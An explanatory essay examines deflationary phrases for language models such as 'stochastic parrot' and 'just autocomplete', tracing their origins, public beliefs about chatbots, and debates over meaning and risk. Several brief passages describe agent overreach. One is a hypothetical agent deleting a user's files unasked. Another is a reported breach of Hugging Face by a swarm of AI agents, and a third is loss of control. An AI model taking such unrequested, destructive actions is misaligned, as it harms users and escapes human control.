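# Deflationary descriptions of language models and perceived AI risk

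## What the descriptions claim and what is meant by perceived risk

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time by calculating how the text is likely to continue. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Many people describe them as "autocomplete", "just statistics" or "stochastic parrots", a phrase from a 2021 paper by the computational linguist Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, the psychologist Zhicheng Lin (2026) lists others, including "bullshit generators", "high-tech parlor tricks" and "a blurry JPEG of all the text on the Web". These descriptions are deflationary, meaning that they present a language model as only some simple process, and so as less than it seems.

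Some critics of the AI industry use phrases like "just autocomplete" to warn people against trusting its products. Other researchers worry that these phrases lead people to underestimate what the products can do. To judge either view, a reader needs to know roughly how language models work, exactly what the phrases claim, and which dangers people have in mind when they call AI risky.

### How a language model produces text

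Language models work on tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024), the software that prepares text for OpenAI's GPT-4 splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". The older GPT-3 treats the number 940 as one token but 941 as two, "9" and "41", which largely explains why language models can struggle with arithmetic on longer numbers.

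Next-token prediction means assigning a probability to each possible next token, given the text so far. *Language processing in humans and computers* (2024) illustrates this with the unfinished question "What is the next word that I am going to …", using whole words instead of tokens. The last row below is the remaining probability.

| Next word | Probability |
|---|---|
| say | 1/2 (50%) |
| write | 1/8 (12.5%) |
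| swallow | 1/30 (about 3.3%) |
| all other words together | 41/120 (about 34.2%) |

In this illustration, the probability of "say" is the number of times the phrase occurs with that ending in a collection of text, divided by the number of times it occurs with any ending. Counting does not work for longer passages, because most of them have never occurred before. A language model therefore computes its probabilities with a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers (its parameters, or weights) arranged in many layers. The network can use every earlier token when it calculates the next one, for instance to determine which noun "it" refers to.

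A further rule, the decoding policy, selects one token from the list of probabilities. A policy that always takes the most likely token would choose "say" every time, while one that samples in proportion to the probabilities would choose "write" about one time in eight. The software then adds the selected token to the text and repeats the calculation. In an example from *Words as Difference Makers* (2026), a model continues a passage ending in "process of knowledge" by adding "acquisition", a comma, "justification", another comma, "and", and "understanding", each in a separate step.

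### Training, and the loop that makes an agent

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. The parameters start out random, so the first predictions are no better than chance. At each step, the training software compares the prediction with the token that follows and computes a penalty, usually −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. With the figures in the table, the penalty is 0.69 if the text continues with "say" and 3.40 if it continues with "swallow". The software then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over billions of steps. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but, as Millière and Buckner point out, has no built-in preference for text that is true, useful or inoffensive.

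Developers then fine-tune the base model, meaning they train it further on a smaller, more selective set of examples, such as instructions paired with good responses.

Reinforcement learning, by contrast, makes outputs more likely when they earn a high score, whether or not they resemble existing text. With human feedback, people rank several responses to the same prompt, and developers use the rankings to train a second model that gives responses a numerical score. For mathematics and programming, an automatic check of the answer can supply the score instead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, lists this method among the standard ones. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both change the parameters that pretraining set. Lin stresses this because many people imagine an untouched text predictor with a removable filter on top.

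An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, so that its outputs act on files, programs or websites and it receives the results. Suppose a user asks an agent to remove the duplicate files in a folder. The model outputs the text of a command that lists the files. The surrounding software runs the command and adds the list to the model's input. The model then outputs a command that deletes one of the duplicates, and the loop continues until the task ends. The model produces each command through next-token prediction, and the process deletes files from the user's folder. Eryk Salvaggio (2026), a critic of the industry, grants in *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI* that the recent advances are real. He says companies now sell agents more as systems that build things than as systems that know things.

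### Three claims in one phrase

"It is just autocomplete" can be a claim about mechanism, namely that the system outputs one token at a time based on the text so far. Lin lists the phrase as a misconception but accepts that this claim about mechanism is accurate for current models.

The same words can be a claim about mind, that the system does not understand what it outputs and intends nothing by it. Bender makes this claim in an interview with El Español, *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), and argues that readers imagine a mind behind the text because human language normally has one behind it. Philosophers discuss the claim under the name "deflationism". *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the view that no attribution of mental states to language models is accurate, while inflationism holds that at least some are. The paper adds that few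 writers defend either position for all mental states. Most argue about one capacity, such as grasping meaning, and a conclusion about that capacity does not settle whether the models have beliefs or conscious experience.

Finally, the phrase can be a claim about behaviour, to the effect that the system cannot do a certain thing, or cannot be dangerous.

A reader can accept one of these claims and reject the others. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) distinguish two phrases that many people treat as synonyms. Calling a model a "stochastic parrot" implies that it does not know what its output means, whereas calling it a "next-word predictor" describes how it produces that output. A next-word predictor could in principle be sensitive to meaning, and real parrots mimic sounds without predicting words.

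In conversation, people easily run together claims about mechanism, mind and behaviour. In the sentence "It only predicts the next word, so it can't decide to hurt anyone," the first half describes the mechanism and is correct apart from the word "only." The second half brings in the mind, since deciding is something people do on purpose. The listener also takes it as an assurance that nobody will get hurt, but the only support for that is a fact about how the text is produced. If an agent working in a folder deletes the wrong files, the owner loses them whether or not anything inside the system made a decision.

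Published commentary contains the same step. TechCentral.ie's *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems* responds to warnings from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left the AI company Anthropic, by arguing that AI cannot decide to wipe out humanity because "AI cannot decide anything as it lacks a mind". This may well be right as a claim about minds, but it answers a warning about extinction only if a system without a mind cannot act in ways that lead to extinction, and the column does not argue for that. The column still does not treat AI as harmless. It names autonomous weapons and the easier design of weapons of mass destruction as real routes to catastrophe, with humans at fault, and it describes as "extremely bad" a breach by a swarm of AI agents of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

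Millière and Buckner call a closely related error the Redescription Fallacy. A critic describes a system in simpler terms, as statistics, linear algebra or next-token prediction, and concludes that it cannot have some cognitive capacity. By that reasoning, a piano could not produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings. The inference is valid only with separate evidence that a system fitting the description cannot have that capacity.

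The phrase itself cannot supply that evidence, because next-token prediction is compatible with very different behaviour. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber imagine one system for questions about baseball and another for baking advice. Both predict tokens, so token prediction cannot explain why the baseball system gives poor advice on whisking an egg. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) defends its own experiments with a similar argument, that the mechanism alone does not predict why three models with different training diverged on the same test. The tools connected to a model also affect what it can do. Lin cites GeneGPT, which connects a language model to genetics databases and scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

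Facts about mechanism can help predict behaviour, but they have to be specific. For example, language models are known to miscount the letter "r" in "strawberry". Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues explain that the model may receive the word as "str", "aw" and "berry", and so has no direct access to the letters. This suggests that the model will have trouble with spelling tasks in general, but not much about whether it reasons, and the failure resembles poor eyesight more than poor thinking. "It predicts the next token" is far less informative, because it is equally true of right and wrong answers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) makes a similar point about training, arguing that we can learn little from the objective about how a network comes to fulfil it.

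### Deflationary, mechanistic and anthropomorphic descriptions

Suppose a model answers "Canberra" when someone asks for the capital of Australia. "The model gave 'Canberra' the highest probability" is a mechanistic description because it explains how the output came about. "It only picks the most likely word" is deflationary because "only" adds the claim that nothing more is involved. "It knew the answer" is anthropomorphic because it describes the model in words that normally apply to people.

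A text can therefore avoid human-like words without being deflationary. In her El Español interview, Bender recommends saying that we enter text into ChatGPT, instead of the usual wording that we talk to it. This removes the suggestion of a conversation partner without describing what the system can or cannot do. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calls language models and image generators "synthetic media generating machines". By itself, the term is close to a plain statement of function, but it becomes deflationary in an article arguing that "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies.

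A mechanistic description can even be admiring. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber quote the computer scientist Murray Shanahan as a proponent of the "just next token" view. He calls next-token prediction an engineering fact about what the models do, but adds that it "is sufficient for solving previously unseen reasoning problems", which could leave a listener more impressed than before.

An experiment that replaces "the AI thinks" with "the system processes" compares anthropomorphic with mechanistic wording. If participants worry about AI equally under both wordings, that does not show that "it is just autocomplete" has no effect, because no participant read that phrase.

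### Which risks people have in mind

Perceived AI risk is how likely or how bad people believe harm from AI to be. It can be higher or lower than the actual risk, and the term means little unless it refers to a specific harm.

Present harms are those that ordinary use already causes, such as biased outputs, false information and over-reliance, where people accept what a system produces without enough checking. Misuse is harm that a person causes on purpose with the help of AI, such as fraud, cyberattacks or weapons development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, a skill useful to both attackers and defenders. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct them. The report, which covers evidence from before December 2025, judged that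 the systems of that time lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. It groups the risks slightly differently from this section, placing loss of control with unreliability under "malfunctions" and treating over-reliance as a risk to society as a whole.

A single description can reduce one of these concerns and increase another. Random Lengths News' *The Danger Isn't That AI Is Too Smart* (2026) describes language models as "rapidly generating statistical predictions" to dismiss the fear of a superior machine intelligence. It also warns about unintelligent systems making consequential decisions. In one of its examples, a con artist spread the claim across the internet that he was a San Francisco 49ers player, and an AI search tool confirmed it when his victims looked him up. A reader persuaded by the article would worry less about loss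 of control and more about false information.

A survey with one general question about AI risk could miss a change in which risks concern a reader. Suppose a reader rates loss of control at 6 out of 10 and false information at 4 before reading a deflationary description, then rates them at 4 and 6 afterwards. The average is 5 both times. Concern about misuse might not change, because the intention comes from a human and the model doesn't need a mind to be misused.

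Writers on the subject also expect different effects. Lin holds that treating language models as mere parrots understates the risks from unreliability, scale and misuse. Similar language in the Random Lengths News article is meant to have nearly the opposite effect. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber write that if everyone came to believe that AI systems are just next-token predictors, it would be hard to see an existential threat in them or to blame them for biased outputs. However, a system can pose a risk even if it isn't blamed. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a case that Lin discusses, a tribunal held the airline liable for false information that its chatbot gave a customer, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot could bear separate responsibility. None of these writers measured how the phrases affect listeners. Their expectations are hypotheses, and anyone testing them would have to ask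 listeners about each kind of harm separately.

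## How the phrases spread among researchers, the press and the public

"Stochastic parrot" has a known origin and a fairly well-recorded history. "Autocomplete" and "just statistics" are much harder to trace because both were ordinary expressions before anyone applied them to language models.

### A research paper and a dispute at Google

Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell presented *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* at a conference in March 2021, three months after the press began writing about it. The paper warned about several risks of ever larger language models and used the parrot as a metaphor for a system that produces fluent text without understanding it.

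Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team, and several of her co-authors also worked for the company. After the group submitted the paper, Google asked Gebru to withdraw it or remove the names of Google employees. She refused to do either without further discussion and said she would plan her departure if there was none. On 2 December 2020, Google told her it was accepting her resignation. Gebru says the company fired her. Bender says in a Northeastern University interview, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, that she is still upset about how Google treated her co-authors, but that the affair had the "silver lining" of bringing the paper to public attention.

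At first, newspapers seem to have been reporting a conflict at a technology company more than a new name for language models. Bender's web page *Stochastic Parrots* lists 34 items of press coverage from December 2020 to January 2024, 26 of which appeared before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Twelve of the 34 headlines name Google. Only three contain the phrase "stochastic parrot" or a translation of it, and two of those date from November 2023 or later. By September 2021, the coverage listed included articles in German, Norwegian, Japanese, Marathi, Italian and Spanish. Because Bender chose the items herself, the list is better evidence of when and where the coverage appeared than of how much there was.

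Specialists picked up the phrase "stochastic parrot" before ChatGPT appeared. Garson O'Toole (2022) proposed it as the most interesting phrase of 2021 in a message titled *Phrase* to the American Dialect Society's mailing list. He sent the message on 10 October 2022, about seven weeks before ChatGPT's release, and added that anyone studying computational linguistics had probably heard the phrase.

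### ChatGPT and the word-of-the-year vote

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Four days later Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". He did not explain the phrase, so he presumably expected many of his followers to know it. The joke applies the description to people too, so the description no longer makes language models seem inferior to human speakers. According to a magazine profile quoted in Languagehat's *Linguist vs Chatbots*, Bender was not amused and objected that people do not simply produce words according to their probability.

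In February 2023 the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang added another comparison in a *New Yorker* essay, "ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web". A JPEG is an image file that saves space by discarding detail. Chiang compared ChatGPT to a compressed copy of the web's text, which keeps the general outline and fills the gaps with plausible material. Like "autocomplete", the comparison explains why a chatbot can give a fluent answer that is false, but it does so in terms of storage rather than prediction.

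The American Dialect Society, which studies English in North America, voted on the words of 2023 in January 2024 (American Dialect Society, 2024). Ben Zimmer, who chaired its New Words Committee, told the language museum Planet Word that the society had created a special category for AI-related terms because it had received plenty of nominations for them.

| AI-related word of 2023 | First round | Runoff |
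|---|---|---|
| stochastic parrot | 106 | 147 |
| ChatGPT | 111 | 130 |
| prompt engineer | 40 | – |
| hallucination | 10 | – |
| LLM | 6 | – |

"Stochastic parrot" trailed by five votes before winning the runoff with 53%. It also came fourth of nine nominees for the overall word of the year, which "enshittification" won.

The ballot defined a stochastic parrot as a language model that can generate plausible text "without having any understanding", which treats a claim about mind as settled. The voters were a few hundred people at an event held alongside a linguists' conference, and the society says its members vote in fun. Bender also attended and spoke about how the phrase had taken off. The result is good evidence that people who study language knew and liked the phrase, but little evidence about anyone else.

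Zimmer also wrote a *Wall Street Journal* column about the winning phrase, "stochastic parrot", and Language Log's *Stochastic popinjay and Perso-Arabic art / adab* quotes it at length. In the column, Bender observes that people often credit the phrase to other researchers, who are men, and that those who expect language models to reach general intelligence hear it as an insult to the machines. She has since complained that people use it to insult one another. She now prefers readers to think of the verb "to parrot", because real parrots undoubtedly have inner lives of some kind.

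By 2025 the phrase "stochastic parrots" had itself become a subject of study. *Unsafe AI for Education* (2025) is an interview with Bender about the metaphor's influence on education and popular debate. The Spanish translation, "loros estocásticos", had appeared in a headline in the magazine *Science for the People* by September 2021. Bender's views still interested a general newspaper, El Español, which interviewed her in 2026. *Loros estocásticos*, a column in the Mexican newspaper Noroeste, explains the phrase to readers who may never have heard it. The columnist describes how chatbots predict words, recommends a book by Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, and concludes that people should learn to use the technology without mistaking simulation for reality.

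Opinion in the technology industry may have moved the other way. An essay on the website Wisdom of Crowds reports that mocking the 2021 paper has become fashionable in Silicon Valley, though this is one writer's impression. The writer largely agrees with the paper that language models understand nothing, and also expects AI to "profoundly reshape the economy". In the terms used earlier, the essay makes a deflationary claim about mind but not about behaviour.

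### What citations and news coverage can measure

This evidence shows that the phrase spread, but not how widely. Citation counts for the 2021 paper are a poor measure of that spread. The paper also covers the environmental impact and financial cost of large models and bias in their training data, so a researcher may cite it without accepting the comparison with a parrot, or to attack it.

There seems to be no published count of how often journalists describe language models as parrots, autocomplete or statistics. Researchers have measured the opposite habit of describing models as if they were human. In 2024 the computer scientist Myra Cheng and three colleagues introduced AnthroScore, an automatic measure of how far a text treats something as human. They found that news headlines did this more than the research papers the articles reported on. Newspaper readers may therefore see models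 described as "thinking" or "knowing" more often than they would in the papers themselves.

### The comparisons people make for themselves

Cheng later used AnthroScore in the largest study of how ordinary people describe AI, *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like … because …" in their own words, whereas most surveys offer a list of answers. They explained that they cared more about how people were thinking than about accuracy.

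The researchers recruited 12,933 people between May 2023 and August 2024 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Technical problems interrupted the work for four months, leaving 12 months with roughly 1,000 participants each. The sample closely matched the US population in gender, ethnicity, education and age, but people who answer online surveys for money are probably more at ease with computers than the average adult. The researchers discarded answers that closely resembled ChatGPT's and ended up with about 11,800 usable metaphors.

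They sorted these in three steps:

1. Software converted each metaphor into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that metaphors with similar meanings had similar numbers. A clustering program then placed about 80% of the metaphors in 50 groups.
2. The researchers discussed the groups and merged related ones until 20 remained. For example, they combined a group about stringing ideas together with one about a chef combining ingredients, and named the result "synthesizer".
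3. Each leftover metaphor joined the closest group if it was similar enough. In the end, 10,629 metaphors belonged to one of the 20 groups.

The most common comparisons were with a tool such as a calculator or a Swiss Army knife (10%), a brain (10%) and a search engine (9%). Assistants (8%), robots (8%) and computers (7%) followed. "Thief", which appears in the paper's title, accounted for only 0.5%, or 57 people.

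None of the 20 groups is about autocomplete, prediction or parrots. The closest is "mirror" (4%), which covers descriptions of AI as something that reflects or imitates people. A few participants did express the idea, including one who wrote, "Its a computer predicting the next word It has no understanding". Such answers were either too rare or too scattered among other groups to form their own. The comparisons with tools, search engines and computers are not necessarily deflationary, because someone can call AI a tool and still consider it very powerful.

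To score human-likeness, Cheng and colleagues hid the word "AI" in each metaphor and used a language model to estimate which pronoun would fit the gap:

score = log [ (P(he) + P(she)) / P(it) ]

A positive score means that "he" or "she" is more likely than "it". "AI is a teacher" has a positive score because "he is a teacher" is far more natural than "it is a teacher". To measure warmth and competence, the researchers compared each metaphor's embedding with the embeddings of words that people associate with being warm or cold, competent or incompetent.

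Over the period, the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% and average warmth by 41%, while average competence fell by 8%. Participants increasingly compared AI to a teacher, a friend or an assistant, and less often to a computer, a search engine or a synthesizer. The trend for "mirror" is uncertain because the paper's text and graph show a clear decline (a correlation with time of −0.70), but one of its tables shows +0.69.

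In the middle of this period, the American Dialect Society honoured a phrase that denies language models any understanding, while the wider public was increasingly comparing AI to people. That need not mean that more people believed AI had a mind, because the pronoun test counts any comparison with a human role, whatever the person meant by it. One participant, for example, compared AI to a professor "because it always has the answer", which is a remark about knowledge rather than feelings or intentions.

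People who compared AI to a brain or a god also tended to trust it more, while those who compared it to a thief tended to trust it less. Age, gender, ethnicity, the date and how often participants used AI together explained 12% of the variation in trust and 10% of the variation in willingness to use AI in future. Adding the metaphors and the scores for warmth, competence and human-likeness raised these figures to 21% and 18%. Frequent use was the best single predictor, followed by warmth and competence, and human-likeness was a weaker one.

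However, more human-like metaphors did not always go with greater trust. Women used more human-like metaphors than men but trusted AI less. The study also cannot show whether a metaphor changes a person's trust or merely expresses it. Each participant answered only once, and inventing a metaphor just before the trust questions may have influenced their answers. Trust is also not the opposite of perceived risk, since a person may rely on a chatbot for recipes and still worry that criminals will use it for fraud.

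### How people think a chatbot answers

A metaphor gives only a rough idea of how someone thinks AI works. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults directly what they thought an AI system does when someone asks it a question (margin of error 3.2 percentage points). The education researcher Punya Mishra analysed the public data in *How do people think AI works?* (2026). The table shows the respondents' answers.

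| Answer chosen | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| It looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| It guesses what words should come next, based on patterns it learned | 28% |
| It follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| A human in the background writes each answer | 6% |

The correct answer, guessing the next words, came a distant second with 28%. It would have received about 25% if everyone had picked one of the four answers at random. Few respondents believed in a hidden human, so they were clearly not all choosing at random, but the 28% probably includes some lucky guesses. Regular chatbot users did no better, with 27% choosing the correct answer and 44% choosing the database.

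People knew more about what chatbots do than about how they learn to do it. Mishra reports that 86% correctly said that chatbots write text and answer questions. Only 39% knew that AI systems learn to write from huge amounts of existing text, while a third thought that programmers had written down the rules. 51% knew that "hallucination" means that an AI system makes things up.

Some of those who chose the database may have been thinking of web search, which many chatbots offer. A user who sees a list of links below an answer could reasonably conclude that the system looked something up. Even when a chatbot searches the web, the model usually composes the answer itself. In guidance issued in December 2023, the judiciary of England and Wales tried to correct the same misunderstanding by telling judges that public chatbots do not answer from authoritative databases and that their output is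 the combination of words the model predicts to be most likely.

Pew Research Center figures on public awareness help explain why so few people describe chatbots as predicting words. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 5,119 American adults from February 2026. About half (48%) had heard a lot about AI, up from 33% in 2023, the year of Chiang's essay. Asked which technology first came to mind when they thought about AI, about three in ten named chatbots, while 8% mentioned robots or science fiction. About half did not use chatbots at all, and many respondents would have missed a debate about parrots and next-token prediction.

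### A minority view, with a qualification

This evidence suggests that a minority of American adults think chatbots predict words. Probably even fewer hold the deflationary view that chatbots only predict words, because the answer about guessing words contained no "only" or "just". The poll also had no question about whether chatbots understand what they write.

The deflationary claim about mind had much more support among researchers, but there was no consensus among them either. In a 2022 survey of specialists in language technology, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could, with enough data, understand language in some meaningful sense. The question was about what such models could do in principle, so some of the 51% may still have thought that the models of 2022 understood nothing.

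The two-thirds of adults who chose the database or the script also believe that a chatbot is a simple process, and a simpler one than autocomplete, since a machine that retrieves or recites stored answers does not compose anything. To them, "it predicts the next word" would describe a more capable machine than the one they had imagined, but also a less reliable one, because nobody has checked a newly composed answer in advance.

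## The case that the descriptions are accurate and serve as warnings

A language model can write a false sentence as fluently as a true one, and readers can't tell the difference from the wording. Bender, Gebru, McMillan-Major and Mitchell meant "stochastic parrot" as a warning. They thought people credited language models with too much understanding and worried too little about the harm the models could do. Those who defend the phrase today mostly agree on both points, and see no contradiction in calling a system both a parrot and dangerous.

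### What a parrot lacks

The argument in the 2021 paper starts from how people talk to one another. A speaker intends to convey something, which linguists call communicative intent, and has some idea of what the listener knows and believes. The listener works out what the speaker probably meant. If someone near an open window says "It's cold in here", the listener may hear a request to close it, although the words don't contain one. People read texts by strangers in the same way, forming a rough picture of the writer and using it to interpret the words.

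"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that a language model produces text without intending to communicate and without a model of the world or of the reader's state of mind, because its training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. The paper concludes that readers supply the meaning themselves and that the coherence they find is "in the eye of the beholder".

A stochastic parrot, then, is a system that stitches together sequences of words from its training data according to how probably they combine, "without any reference to meaning". ("Stochastic" means involving probability.)

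The paper also cites experiments. In one, from 2019, Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao studied BERT, a Google language model that scored 77% on a test of reasoning about arguments. They found that it relied on cues such as the word "not", which appeared more often in correct answers. On a version of the test without those cues, BERT did no better than guessing. This is good evidence that a high score can overstate what a model has learned, but it concerns one early model and one test.

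### The octopus argument

The main argument about meaning comes from *Climbing towards NLU*, which Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller published in 2020. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.) They call anything observable about language its form, such as marks on a page or sounds. Meaning is a relation between forms and intents:

M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions, I is the set of communicative intents, and each pair (e, i) in M links an expression to an intent a speaker could use it to convey. Understanding an expression means recovering the speaker's intent. A model trained only on text receives many expressions but no intents, so Bender and Koller conclude that it cannot learn how the two are related.

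Bender and Koller illustrate this with a story about two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at finding patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

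Small talk goes well. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B the instructions and asks how it worked out. The octopus does not know what a coconut or a rope is, so it can only reply vaguely, for example by praising the idea. Later, a bear attacks A, who has some sticks and urgently asks how to make a weapon. The octopus has no useful advice. Its earlier replies had seemed meaningful because A read meaning into them.

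In lecture slides on the same paper, Bender says that babies do not learn a language from television or radio alone, because they need interaction. This supports the idea that exposure to form is not enough for people. A language model learns very differently and from far more text, so it may not have the same limitation.

The main reply is that much of meaning comes from relations between concepts. In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that language models probably capture this part of meaning. Most people who use the word "quark", for instance, have never observed one and know the word only through its connections to other words. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that researchers can't determine what a model means from its training data or objective, and have to examine how its internal states relate to each other. Defenders of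 Bender and Koller can answer that a person who reads about quarks already understands many other words through experience, whereas a text-only model has no such starting point.

The bear is a less convincing test today, since an ordinary chatbot will suggest ways to fend one off with sticks. This shows that a system could lack meaning in Bender and Koller's sense and still give useful answers in situations where the octopus fails. It does not refute their claim about meaning, because the octopus had overheard only two people, while a chatbot's training data includes a great deal of advice about bears. They also accepted that a system might learn some meaning from text combined with other kinds of data, so their argument applies less directly to models also trained on images.

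### Whether the description still fits

Bender returned to the phrase in 2026 with an essay titled "Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions". In an interview, El País' *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026), she repeated her basic claim that language models only manipulate form. Mitchell published her own update, and argues that systems without minds can still act dangerously.

Salvaggio (2026) went through the paper's central passage sentence by sentence in October and accepted most of it, with adjustments. He agrees that a chatbot has no message of its own to send, and he attributes any intent behind the text to the company that built the system to respond to prompts. He allows that a model may have a picture of the world, but only one that arises from how people write. If developers connect the model to live railway data, passengers can use it to find out whether a train has left.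 Salvaggio finds this useful but doubts that it changes much about meaning, because the train's position reaches the model as more text.

He has most trouble with the claim about the reader's state of mind, because developers use people's ratings to adjust a chatbot's answers and so shape the text for an imagined reader. He also considers the objection that much of the training data consists of people sharing thoughts with others. He replies that "a dog can go to church, but it cannot be Catholic", meaning that the data preserves the surface of those exchanges but loses the intent.

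The railway example shows the scope of this defence. If the same system could also buy tickets, whether it understands what a train is might matter to a philosopher, but the passenger would care more that it could now spend money based on current information. Adding tools does not affect Salvaggio's claim, which is about mind and never depended on what the system could do.

Bender has made a stronger claim elsewhere. In a lecture reported in The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, she said that when a language model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared it to a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers. Taken literally, this claim about behaviour is false, since language models do much better than random guessing on many tests. She may have meant that a model produces a probable continuation without checking it against the facts, so its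 correct answers are a by-product of what the training text contained. That is a reasonable warning about relying on a plain language model, but it does not mean the model is as unreliable as the toy.

### Dangers that need no intention

Most of the dangers the 2021 paper describes arise because readers assume that somebody meant the text a language model produces, when nobody did. The table lists the main ones.

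| Danger | How it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prejudice | Models reproduce and can amplify biases in their training text | Calling a woman's account of sexism a "tantrum" |
| Unfair decisions | Biased models form part of systems that sort or rank people and information | Search results that reinforce a stereotype |
| Deliberate misuse | People mass-produce plausible text without caring whether it is true | Filling an extremist message board with invented supporters |
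| Misplaced trust | Fluent wording hides an error | Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after software translated his "good morning" as "attack them" |
| Loss of privacy | Models memorise personal details, which users can extract | Larger models proved easier to attack in this way than smaller ones |

The first danger is that even a very large collection of training text can give some groups' views far more weight than others'. OpenAI collected the text for GPT-2, an early model, from web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to. In a 2016 survey, 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Text generated by a model trained on such a collection may then end up on the web and in the training data of later models, which reinforces the bias.

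Besides the costs of training, the paper warns that researchers could waste years on ever larger models that bring them no closer to real language understanding. Its conclusion goes further, saying that applications designed to imitate humans convincingly bring a risk of "extreme harms" and calling such work "a bright line in ethical AI development".

None of these harms requires the system to have intentions. The translation error led to a man's arrest even though the software had no intent to harm him. Bender and her co-authors consider this absence of intent part of the danger, because readers trust a text partly because they assume someone is accountable for it. A reader who found "it's only a parrot" reassuring would be drawing the opposite conclusion from theirs.

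Bender's later lists of harms are similar. In Gulan (2026), when the interviewer asked about the most urgent risks, she named the spread of synthetic text through the sources people rely on for information. In the slides for her lecture *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"* (2026), she calls on people to speak up about environmental damage and exploitative working conditions.

### Responsibility, and a proposal for new words

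A practical test of communicative intent, according to a note in the 2021 paper, is whether the system or the organisation deploying it is accountable for the truth of what it produces. Steering a model towards a certain topic or style does not create this accountability. Salvaggio makes accountability more prominent by including it in his short definition of stochastic parrots, as systems that produce fluent text with "no informed intention" and "operate without accountability".

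If the system cannot be responsible for what it does, its makers and users have to be. When the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called in March 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, the four authors replied in a joint statement. They argued that the harms were already happening and came from the people and companies that deploy automated systems. Bender made a similar argument to El Español in November 2026. She wants laws that regulate companies instead of the actions of a supposed thinking machine, and she mentioned privacy, fraud, disinformation, cybercrime and the environmental impact of data centres.

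She also blames companies for encouraging the illusion of a mind. They chose to have chatbots refer to themselves as "I" and show moving dots while preparing a reply, as a messaging app does when a friend is typing.

This is why the group cares so much about vocabulary. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about "wishful mnemonics", his term for naming part of a program after the ability its programmer hoped it would have. A programmer who calls a procedure "UNDERSTAND" may come to believe that it understands. McDermott suggested giving the procedure a meaningless name such as "G0034" and then trying to convince others that it understands.

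Inie, Zukerman and Bender took up his term in a 2026 *First Monday* paper, "De-anthropomorphizing 'AI': From wishful mnemonics to accurate nomenclature", which argues for replacing human-like terms with accurate ones. Bender and Inie (2026) make the case for a general audience in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*. They object to saying that a system "makes up" facts, makes "mistakes" or answers questions, and they use the term "probabilistic automation systems". They are concerned that human-like words hide the systems' limitations.

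Writing for EPIC, an American privacy organisation, Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) argue in *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone* that these systems are "products—not people", and that talking about them as people helps large technology companies control the debate about regulation. After reading the *First Monday* paper, Glessmer (2026), who writes about university teaching, decided to replace "AI tools" with "AI products" as well, because a company sells them for profit. "Product" is accurate, but she prefers it for the attitude it encourages, so the new words are not always purely descriptive.

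Rewording can also remove information. "The agent decided to delete the files" suggests a mind. "The company's software deleted the files" avoids that and identifies who can be held responsible, but it doesn't show whether the user ordered the deletion or the system produced the command without any such instruction, which anyone investigating the incident needs to know. An accurate replacement would have to add that nobody had asked for the deletion. Bender herself seems aware that any kind of wording can mislead. The abstract of an interview with her by Bender, Costello and colleagues warns that careless metaphors and human-like language can both hide harms.

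### Prophecies of doom as advertising

El Español also asked Bender whether apocalyptic warnings about AI are an economic strategy, and she said yes. In her view, those who think AI will kill everyone and those who think it will solve every problem are telling the same story. Both treat AI as inevitable and imminent, and assume that companies have built all-powerful machines or are about to. The press then discusses only whether the machines will be good or bad, and customers come away thinking that a super-technology exists and that they had better buy it soon.

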